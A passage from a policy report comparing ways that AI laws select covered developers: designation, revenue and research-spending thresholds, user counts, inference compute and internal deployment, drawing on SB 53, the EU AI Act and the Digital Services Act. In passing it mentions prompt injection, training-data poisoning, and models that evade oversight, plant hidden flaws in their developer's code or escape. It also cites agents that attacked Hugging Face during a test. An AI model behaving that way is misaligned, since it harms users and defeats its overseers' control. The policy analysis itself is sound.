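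Coverage under the US executive order could help a developer find customers. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models, easier to obtain for local authorities and critical infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. An American developer might therefore want the NSA to recognise its model as unusually good at cybersecurity, whereas a developer designated in the EU gets little besides more duties and so has good reason to object.

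According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order's language on licensing and preclearance provides only that the section containing it does not authorise such requirements. Officials can't use that section to block a release, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

### The restriction on two Anthropic models

In the same month, the government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two named models, which interrupted access to them. This was an intervention, whereas the executive order only identifies models for a voluntary scheme. A company could therefore decline to give the government early access and still have to cut off foreign customers.

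It is unclear whether officials applied any published test. They did not wait for the executive order's benchmark, which agencies had until August 1 to complete. The restriction may have been justified by information the government couldn't disclose. But without a known test, other developers can't judge whether their models might face the same order, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated an equally capable model from another company the same way.

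### Flexibility and its costs

The best argument for designation is that important facts often emerge late. A small company might distil a frontier model, and users might discover months later that the new model is very good at hacking when it has the right tools. A compute threshold would never cover this model, and a test at release could easily miss the ability. An authority could designate the model as soon as it had the evidence. As with retesting, this would help less with an open-weight model.

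Designation is also harder to evade than a fixed test, because a developer can't easily plan around an authority that is free to consider other evidence. Classified tests strengthen this advantage, since a model is much less likely to have learned the answers in training. OpenAI worried that Astra's score on ExploitBench reflected answers learned this way.

However, a government could get this benefit by keeping only the individual tasks secret and publishing the abilities it tests, the scoring method and the pass mark. Developers could then build similar tests and estimate their results before release. Under the NSA's process, a developer has to ask the NSA. That may be acceptable for a voluntary scheme, but it would be a poor basis for a rule with penalties, because a company couldn't tell from the rule whether it was breaking it.

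Expertise is another constraint. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but a test of hacking ability would not identify a model that helps people make biological weapons. The EU's criteria are broad enough to cover both dangers, so the Commission needs staff who can assess both. Erben and colleagues ask how many models the authorities can realistically evaluate in depth, and they propose concentrating on 10 to 20, partly because capacity is limited. Designation can serve as a backstop for capable small models only if the authorities have time to look for them.

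Broad criteria also give a developer more to dispute in court. Under a compute threshold, the parties mostly argue about how much compute the developer used. The Act lists seven criteria without weights, so the Commission could emphasise a model's benchmark results while the developer emphasised its small size and few users, and both would be relying on the text. A voluntary scheme avoids most of this litigation because a company that dislikes its designation can decline to take part.

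Political pressure can affect which risks an authority covers as well as which companies. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) want the Commission to consider how many people use a model, because a widely used chatbot could gradually shift public opinion even if it isn't especially capable. They acknowledge that a focus on bias and discrimination could make the law more contentious where people see these as political questions rather than technical safety issues. In the United States, the NSA director serves under the Secretary of War, so an administration that wanted to favour or punish a company would have some influence over the decision. A biased decision does little damage as long as coverage is voluntary, but an order that cuts off a company's foreign customers can do far more, which strengthens the case for a published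 test.

Publishing reasons would reduce several of these problems. If the Commission explained each designation and each successful rebuttal, later developers could compare their models with earlier cases, and a court would have specific reasons to review. Article 52 doesn't require such explanations, but it allows them as long as the Commission protects trade secrets. The NSA would find this harder because its evidence is classified, though it could publish the number of models it had covered and the general kind of ability that led to each decision.

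## Triggers based on company revenue and research spending

A legislature can avoid judging individual models by attaching duties to the companies that build them, an approach called entity-based regulation. The trigger is then the developer's annual revenue, research budget or a similar measure, which a regulator can check without knowing much about machine learning. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a revenue threshold of $500 million.

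Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. They prefer research spending to revenue as the trigger. Ball had criticised SB 1047's compute threshold the year before.

### Why the company and not the model

Their main claim is that much of the danger comes from how a company works, regardless of the properties of its models. For example, a foreign rival could steal a powerful new training method that a developer guarded badly and use it to build a dangerous model, or an employee the developer hired carelessly could sabotage its safety systems. A rule that applies only to the developer's models would not cover either failure.

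Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold. When a company uses a model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the staff and software around it.

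The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well, since it involved hundreds of agents and a weakness in OpenAI's own test environment. However, SB 53 already covered OpenAI as a large developer, and OpenAI still had no duty to report the attack. The case therefore supports broadening companies' duties more than changing how the law chooses which companies to cover.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that developers would avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding one brought them under the law. A company covered because of its size would be covered whether or not it looked.

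Regulating by company also avoids the need to define a "new" model, which is difficult because developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and add software to them. SB 53 requires a report whenever a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company disclose at regular intervals what it has learned about all the models it is training, storing or using, with an extra disclosure when it makes a major decision likely to add much capability or risk. These disclosures would also cover capable models below the compute threshold, for which SB 53 requires no report.

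These arguments mostly concern what a company should have to do, and don't settle which companies a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could cover every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulate all of that developer's risky activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although it would still have the problems of counting compute. For example, if a covered model discovers a better design for AI models, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the new model is covered too.

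### Banks, insurers and medicines

American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with requirements that can depend on their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this is because financial products change quickly and their safety depends heavily on the firm behind them. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because developing one is slow, the process changes little from year to year, and a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

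The safety of a model that runs on its developer's computers can change after release, because the developer can change its safeguards and attackers can find new ways around them. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read, or plant text in the training data that makes the model misbehave months later. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use the model, such an attack could do great damage even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

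The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which are more like the pill because the developer can't change the copies that other people hold. Size is also a better guide to danger in banking than in AI. A large bank's failure usually costs more people more money, but even a small laboratory could publish a model that helps people make a biological weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject rules based on what people use AI for. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. By their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

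### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The term refers to work on models trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. The wording and the amount are illustrative. A legislature could choose a different figure, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

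They expect frontier rules to apply to only five to ten companies in the United States. A high enough threshold would exempt start-ups and let the government concentrate its few experts on the companies that matter most.

They consider two objections. One is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries. A developer spending $2.4 billion could create three companies that each spend $800 million, below the threshold. Other fields of law have long dealt with this trick. Banking rules treat companies under common control as linked, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier. This answer is convincing for American companies whose ownership is known.

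The more serious objection is that models well behind the frontier might become good enough to help people make biological weapons, and a rule for the biggest spenders would miss their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer". If there were only a few such developers, a second entity-based rule could cover them. Otherwise, strict controls on who may possess powerful models might be necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They most firmly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still want rules for the largest developers because they expect the newest dangers to appear there.

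DeepSeek shows how large this gap could be. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the 2.9 million chip-hours it reported for V3 and R1 would cost about $9 million, or less than 1% of the sample threshold. That figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so DeepSeek's research budget was certainly larger, but a company could do similar work for far less than $1 billion a year. A spending trigger is therefore not much better than a compute threshold at covering efficient followers, though it is better at covering a rich, leading developer whose individual models need little compute.

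### From $100 million to $500 million

On July 7, 2025, the day Carnegie published the paper, Anthropic released *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which proposes transparency rules for only the largest developers. The proposal gives annual revenue of around $100 million as an example of a threshold the company had discussed internally. It also gives an alternative based on spending, which a later section covers.

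California adopted the same revenue figure nine days later. SB 53 had covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, records an amendment that added revenue of more than $100 million as a second condition. The analysis cites Anthropic's proposal and describes the amendment as a way to spare smaller start-ups. The bill's draft findings had stated that the compute threshold captured only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but the enacted law does not include that finding.

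By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, so the number looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of which companies can afford to comply. The increase did not exempt Anthropic, which supported the bill, because its 2025 revenue had already passed $500 million.

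The September version was broader in one respect. Under the July version, a developer below the revenue line had no duties, even if its model was above the compute threshold. The final law gives such a developer some duties, though fewer than a developer above the line.

| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
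| Report with each new frontier model | basic facts, such as release date and intended uses | basic facts and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Published safety framework | no | yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state | no | yes, normally every three months |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | yes | yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | no | yes |
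| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

The California law requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its section on civil penalties mentions only large developers. An employee of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns.

The legislature also made the figure harder to change. The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature has to pass. The department must keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" frontier developers, so it could recommend replacing revenue with another measure of resources.

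New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed by July 2025, originally used the cost of compute to identify large developers. A later version used the $500 million revenue figure instead, and Illinois adopted the same figure in 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw that, under compute thresholds, two states could count the same training run differently and only one would cover the model, a problem that a shared revenue figure avoids.

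### Affiliates and gross revenue

In California, a developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through other companies.

The July draft counted only the developer's own revenue, so a conglomerate with sales of $50 billion could have avoided the law by putting its AI laboratory into a separate company with sales of $50 million. The affiliate rule adds the two companies' revenue together. It also adds the revenue of sister companies, so a person who controls both a car manufacturer and an AI laboratory could not claim that the laboratory is a small business.

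An investor can supply a lot of money without having control, which SB 53 doesn't define. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company plans for a vehicle run by its seven co-founders to hold 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, and for strategic partners to have minimal voting rights. With that structure, the revenue of a technology company that had invested billions in Anthropic would probably not count towards Anthropic's total. This makes no difference for Anthropic now, but it could for a young laboratory with a rich backer.

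The law doesn't define "gross revenues" either. The phrase is broad enough to include sales of any product in any country, such as a supermarket chain's groceries. The missing definition is more likely to cause problems when another company resells a developer's model. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to the model and the cloud company keeps 20%. Depending on the contracts, the developer might record revenue of $600 million or $480 million, and only the first exceeds the law's threshold.

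### The year in which Anthropic became large

A company's annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If the company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its revenue for the calendar year. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts Anthropic's run rate at about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its actual revenue for those years was $386 million and $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

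SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the same figures show how its revenue test would have worked in earlier years.

| Revenue year | Anthropic's revenue | Year in which it would count | Large with a $500 million line? | Large with a $100 million line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 2024 | no | no |
| 2024 | $386 million | 2025 | no | yes |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 2026 | yes | yes |

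Anthropic would therefore first have counted as large in 2026, provided it had also trained a model above the compute threshold. Throughout 2025 it would have had only the shorter list of duties, although it was one of the world's leading developers and had started the year with a run rate twice the revenue threshold. With the July figure of $100 million, it would have counted as large in 2025.

The filing also allows a rough estimate of when Anthropic's 2025 revenue passed $500 million. A run rate of $1 billion is about $83 million a month. Revenue for the first half of the year was $1.163 billion, which fits growth of about 28% a month from that starting point. At this pace, the year's revenue would have passed $500 million in late April, about eight months before the company's legal status changed. A developer that passed $500 million in January would wait almost a year for the same change.

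The lag didn't matter in Anthropic's case because the law wasn't yet in force. But a new developer that grew as quickly could release several frontier models in the year its revenue rose from $386 million to over $4 billion, without publishing a safety framework or risking a civil penalty.

A legislature could shorten the lag by measuring revenue over the previous four quarters instead of the previous calendar year. If Anthropic's revenue had merely stayed at $83 million a month, it would have earned about $250 million in the first quarter of 2025. Adding the last three quarters of 2024 brings the total to more than $500 million, so Anthropic would have counted as large by the end of March under a quarterly check. The lag would have been much shorter, even with a few months for the company to prepare.

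Using the run rate would be faster still, but one good month could bring a company under the law, since $42 million in monthly revenue gives a run rate above $500 million. The run rate is also easy to confuse with ordinary revenue. In 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic's run rate would approach $10 billion by the end of the year, "more than 10 times what it generated in 2024". That figure is about 26 times Anthropic's actual 2024 revenue.

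### Companies that a revenue line gets wrong

A revenue trigger misses a laboratory that is well funded but sells nothing. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion and spend $2 billion a year without having any revenue. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have only the shorter list of duties under SB 53. Even the basic report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a laboratory that used its model only internally would not have to publish anything about it. The legislature meant the revenue threshold to protect companies that couldn't afford to comply, so the threshold fails even by the legislature's own standard when it reduces the duties of a laboratory with billions of dollars.

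If interest counts as gross revenue, a laboratory could qualify as a large developer without selling anything. For example, a laboratory with $15 billion in the bank at 4% interest receives $600 million a year.

The opposite error is to include a rich company that does little frontier work. For example, a bank with revenue of $50 billion might spend $20 million fine-tuning another company's frontier model. It is unclear whether SB 53 would require the bank to count all of the original training compute. If so, the bank would be a large frontier developer, while a start-up doing the same work would have the shorter list of obligations. Including the bank would waste some of its money and some of the regulator's time, but the bank could easily afford the expense.

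State-backed developers are harder to classify. A laboratory funded by government grants may have no sales, and a court probably would not count the government's taxes as an affiliate's revenue. A private foreign developer may have large sales but publish no accounts, which makes its total revenue hard to establish (a later section covers auditing across borders).

Revenue thresholds also work poorly for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up much of the income it could have earned by selling access, so its revenue may stay low even if the model is as capable as a competitor's paid service. A revenue threshold is therefore more likely to exempt open-weight developers, even though nobody can withdraw their models after release.

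### Measuring research spending

Most of these errors shrink if the law is based on a company's spending on AI development. The table compares California's revenue threshold with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion. It assumes that each developer has also met California's compute test.

| Hypothetical developer | Revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
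| Laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion on research | not covered | covered |
| Laboratory with $50 million in sales and $1.5 billion in research, owned by a conglomerate | covered through its affiliates | covered |
| Bank that spends $20 million on fine-tuning | covered | not covered |
| State laboratory that receives its computing for free | probably not covered | depends on the value given to the computing |
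| Efficient developer with $100 million in sales and $200 million in research | not covered | not covered |

A spending test would also have covered Anthropic earlier. The company had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024, so its operating costs were about $3.4 billion. If at least 30% of this went to research, which is very likely for an AI developer, Anthropic passed the sample threshold that year. It would then have been covered from January 2025, a year earlier than under the revenue test. Under the clause on planned spending, it could have been covered during 2024.

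Planned spending is harder to prove than past spending. A regulator could look at board-approved budgets and computing contracts, but plans change. A developer that honestly planned to spend $900 million and then spent $1.1 billion would be covered only in the following year. One that planned to spend $1.2 billion but ran short of money would face a year of unnecessary duties.

Deciding which costs count as research is harder. Reuters reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Anthropic used some of that computing to train models and some to answer customers' questions, and a company can use the same chips for both. How the costs are divided doesn't matter for Anthropic, whose research spending was far above $1 billion by any reasonable method. But a developer with a computing bill of $1.8 billion and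 few other research costs would be exempt if it assigned half the bill to research and covered if it assigned 60%.

There would also be disputes over how to count spending on chips that a company buys. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion for chips it expects to use for five years. It could report all $3 billion in the first year, when it pays for them, or $600 million a year as they lose value. A competitor that rents the same computing power would report its rent each year. Unless the law specifies one method, one company could exceed the spending threshold while another doing the same research stays below it.

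Companies can also get computing below the market price. A cloud company might give a discount to a laboratory it has invested in, and a government might provide computing for free. A law could count such computing at its market price, but someone would have to estimate that price, and large customers often negotiate their own prices.

Legal costs can also be hard to classify. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 includes $1.5 billion for the settlement of *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate sites. The company's lawyers would call this a legal expense, but a regulator could argue that it was partly the price of training data and should count as research spending. For a smaller developer, how such a settlement is classified could by itself determine whether the law applies.

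Counting safety research toward a research-spending threshold would give a developer just below the threshold a reason to spend less on safety, while excluding it would give the developer a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Counting it is probably better, because few developers would be close enough to a $1 billion threshold for the incentive to matter, and auditors wouldn't have to decide which experiments were really about safety.

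A regulator could check the research spending an American company reports against the company's tax return. Companies can claim tax credits for research, which gives them a reason to report more of it on their returns. The tax rules define research differently, so the totals would not match exactly, but a developer that reported $1.2 billion on its tax return and $700 million to the AI regulator would have to explain the difference.

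## Triggers based on how much a model is used

A deployment trigger depends on a model's use. A law could measure how many people or businesses the model reaches, how much computation is spent running it, or how much the company that built it uses it internally. Revenue and research spending describe a company's resources, but they don't show how many people its models affect or what the models are doing.

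| What the law counts | Who has the figures | Danger it tracks best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People or businesses reached | the company that offers the service | harms that add up over many users, such as persuasion or dependence |
| Computation spent running the model | the developer and the cloud companies that host the model | intensive use, including long attempts at one difficult task |
| Use inside the developer's company | usually only the developer | a model that escapes its controls or sabotages the developer's research |

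These measures can give very different results for the same model. In early August 2026, Astra had no customers, but OpenAI was already using it internally and could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million line

The best-known user threshold is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, which reproduces the provision, the European Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5%.

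Companies count their own users. Search engine providers must publish their average number of users at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under the definitions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), anyone who submits a query is an active user, so a person who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who uses the service all day.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated as one, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The latest user count at the time was 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. The two earliest figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the newest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital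 Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT's published count was already far above the threshold in October 2025, when a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that an assessment had begun. The designation took another ten months, and the extra duties apply only from January 2027. Averaging over six months adds to the delay. The number of users was growing so quickly that ChatGPT search probably had more than 45 million in March 2025, even though its six-month average was 41.3 million.

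Nobody disputed that ChatGPT's 159 million users exceeded the threshold of 45 million, but it was difficult to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. In April, Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing whether the strictest rules could apply. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this but often answers without searching. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. By this reasoning, a chatbot with as many users but no web search might not qualify as a search engine.

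It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. They think the risk assessment might still cover the ordinary chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet settled this. OpenAI warns against using its count for anything other than the Digital Services Act. The figure doesn't show how many people use a particular OpenAI model, since the company can change the model behind ChatGPT without changing the service.

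A company near the threshold can more easily dispute the count. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day, reported 46.6 million users, so a 4% overcount would have been enough to put it above the threshold by mistake. The Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below the threshold for a year. It has ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

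The user count now also affects who enforces the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. This probably changes little for ChatGPT, because the regulation also puts the Office in charge of most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. It matters more for a large platform that builds another company's model into its service and would otherwise deal with national authorities.

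### Ten thousand businesses

The AI Act presumes that a model has market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is well under one in a thousand of the EU's businesses. Market impact is only one of the seven criteria for designation. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a service with more than 45 million users is eligible for the full set of extra duties without any test of what its model can do.

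Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced by Prighter, counts businesses to which a model "has been made available", so a business that opened an account but never used it could count. A model would meet the presumption if 10,000 shops each registered to try it for writing advertisements, but not if 500 hospitals used it for diagnosis. It is also unclear whether a developer must count businesses that get its model through a cloud company.

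The annex lists the number of registered end-users as a separate criterion but gives no threshold for it. Recital 111 (in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya) allows thresholds to reflect the number of users a model may affect, so the Commission could give a model's reach more weight later.

### Harms that grow with the audience

A user count is a good guide to harms that are small for each person but affect many people. Suppose a chatbot changes the political opinion of one user in 1,000. With 159.1 million users, that is about 159,000 people, enough to affect a close election, but with 50,000 users it is only 50. The same applies to bad medical advice, or to a chatbot that sends readers to some news sites and hides others.

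The duties under the Digital Services Act fit these harms. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the services must assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. They must also undergo a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect this access to let researchers study how ChatGPT chooses its sources and whether it takes readers away from publishers.

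A count of monthly users is only a rough guide to dependence. A chatbot that 10 million people talk to for three hours a day is a greater concern than one that 50 million people occasionally ask for a recipe, but only the second exceeds the threshold. A law aimed at dependence should also account for how long people use the service.

The number of users is a poor measure of the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks, because one capable user may be enough to cause a disaster. A specialised biology model with 2,000 users is far below both European thresholds, and most of those users might be harmless researchers. The danger depends on what the model can do and who the other users are.

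A trigger based only on reach can miss the most dangerous models, because developers may restrict access to them. OpenAI's plan to give only a few testers the version of Astra with the most advanced hacking abilities was a sensible precaution that reduces the risk of misuse. But under such a trigger, it would also exempt that version from regulatory duties, including any duty to protect it against theft.

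### Computation spent running the model

A legislature could count inference compute instead of users. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third of the figure for training, so

C ≈ 2 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters in use and T is the number of tokens the model generates. This leaves out the computation needed to read the user's question.

Imagine a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 million users, each of whom asks ten questions a day and gets answers of 1,000 tokens. The daily total is

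2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

In about 500 days, answering questions would take 10^26 operations, as many as California's threshold for training. Now imagine one attacker who has the same model make 1,000 attempts at breaking into a bank, each 100,000 tokens long:

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

The attacker uses a ten-thousandth of the model's daily inference compute. A trigger based on total inference compute would mostly cover popular models, which a user count already covers. A trigger based on one customer's compute use on a single task would come closer to flagging the attacker, but it would also flag many software companies whose agents run all night fixing bugs.

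The case for paying attention to inference is still strong. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference scaling, or using more computation when a model runs, weakens rules based on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make repeated attempts. OpenAI's o1 showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

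Ansari found no obligation tied to inference in the compute thresholds of the EU AI Act or Executive Order 14110, or in Britain's non-statutory approach. Ansari then considers what governments could use to fill this gap, rating 20 mechanisms for monitoring how models run, verifying what providers report and enforcing limits. Fifteen of them, rated "currently deployable" by Ansari, use technology that at least one major provider already operates commercially. The other five need technology that still has to be scaled up, developed further or invented.

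The rating means that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. It assumes a cooperative provider and users with limited skill. Ansari considers none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a provider with the resources of a hostile state. Such a provider could, for example, lie about which model it was running. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgment. When a second person rated seven of the mechanisms, the two raters agreed on five, and the second was more cautious about the other two.

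Cloud companies could supply the usage figures, since they host many models and already bill customers for using them. A government could require them to identify their largest customers and keep records. Ansari notes that this is harder for inference than for training. A training run has one large customer and lasts a long time, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by software. An attacker could divide a task among many accounts. Checking individual requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy than checking the size of a training run.

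An inference trigger is therefore better suited to adding duties for companies that a law already covers than to finding those companies. For example, the law could require a large provider to check the identity of anyone who buys an unusual amount of computing for one task, and to look more closely if the customer was using the model for hacking.

### Models that never leave the company

A model may do its most consequential work before it has any outside users, when a trigger based on user numbers would not apply. A developer can use it to write the code for its successor, run experiments or look for security flaws. If the model inserts a hidden weakness into the developer's software, every later product could inherit it.

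California's SB 53 regulates internal use of models by large frontier developers, although it does not require a public report on a model that stays inside the company. Developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The frameworks must also cover how developers review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

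Large developers send summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. The office must keep the summaries confidential and restrict them to staff who need them. Officials could learn about a dangerous unreleased model before the public does, although they would depend on the developer's own assessment.

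Internal use is still not a coverage trigger, because SB 53 selects these companies by training compute and revenue. Unlike a user count, those tests can apply before release.

Two recent proposals go further than SB 53, though neither quite makes internal deployment a trigger. Amodei's outline would extend its blocking power to internal use, and California's panel wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A legislature could make that amount a trigger, for instance by requiring an outside review once automating AI development took more than a fifth of a company's computing.

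A law could also build on SB 53's phrase and require a developer to notify the state before using a new model "extensively". That word would be hard to define. The number of employees with access would be a bad measure, because one engineer can start a thousand agents. A better measure would be what the model may do without a person's approval, such as changing the company's code, starting a training run or using the internet. These permissions are more directly related to the danger, and the developer has to choose them before the work begins.

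Such a law would need to cover testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a trigger that applied only once staff began using a model for ordinary work would have missed them. Covering every test would be too broad, since developers test unfinished models constantly. A reasonable compromise would be to cover tests in which a model runs as an agent and could do serious damage if it escaped.

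### Copies that nobody counts

All three measures are hard to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the parameters, people can run the model on their own computers without telling anyone. Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts, because one company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may download the same file a thousand times.

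Companies that offer an open-weight model as an online service can count their own users, but the totals stay separate. If ten search services used the same model and each had 10 million EU users, with no overlap between services, the model would reach 100 million people but none of the services would reach 45 million. This can also happen with a closed model that its developer sells through other companies, but the developer at least has billing records.

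Inference compute is no easier to find. Ansari's ratings cover major commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on private computers as a gap. People who have the parameters can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards built into the model. A commercial platform running the modified model can still monitor these users or close their accounts, but they avoid those controls too if they run it on their own hardware.

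A law could presume that an open-weight model has wide reach as soon as the developer publishes its parameters. Regulators would then not have to count the model's users, which nobody can do. But the rule would also cover thousands of small models that hardly anyone uses, so the law would still need a test of what a model can do.

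## Laws and bills that combine several triggers

A compute threshold misses capable models trained with little compute, a revenue threshold misses developers with nothing to sell, and a user count misses models used only inside the company that built them. Most recent American laws and bills on frontier AI therefore use more than one test, and how they combine the tests can matter as much as where they set each threshold.

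### "And", "or" and sequences

A law that joins two tests with "and" applies only to developers that meet both, so it spares more harmless developers but also misses more dangerous ones. Joining the tests with "or" has the opposite effect.

Suppose there are 100 developers and 10 of them have a dangerous model. A compute test finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly includes 9 of the other 90. A revenue test is just as accurate, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. The expected results are:

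| Rule | Dangerous developers covered, out of 10 | Harmless developers covered, out of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test alone | 8 | 9 |
| Compute and revenue | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Compute or revenue | 10 − (10 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 9.6 | 90 − (90 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 17.1 |

It is optimistic to assume that the two tests miss developers independently, because a small company with an efficient model is likely to fall below both thresholds. If both tests miss the same two developers, the "or" rule still covers only 8, so adding a second test helps most when it misses different developers from the first.

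A sequence uses a cheap test to decide who takes an expensive one. In the example, only the 17 developers selected by the compute test would pay for capability tests. But even a perfect capability test could then find at most 8 of the 10 dangerous developers, because the other two would never take it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) favours this kind of design. In its comments on the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' California report, it calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. It also recommends pairing compute thresholds with exemptions and tiered duties.

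The EU's AI Act is closer to an "or" rule, since a model can come under the extra duties by exceeding 10^25 operations or by being designated. The American laws and bills mostly require several triggers to be met together.

### SB 53's two tiers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its lighter duties to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties to those that also exceed a revenue threshold. Revenue alone never brings a developer under the law, so a company with $10 billion in sales and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under it if the company has never trained a model above the compute threshold.

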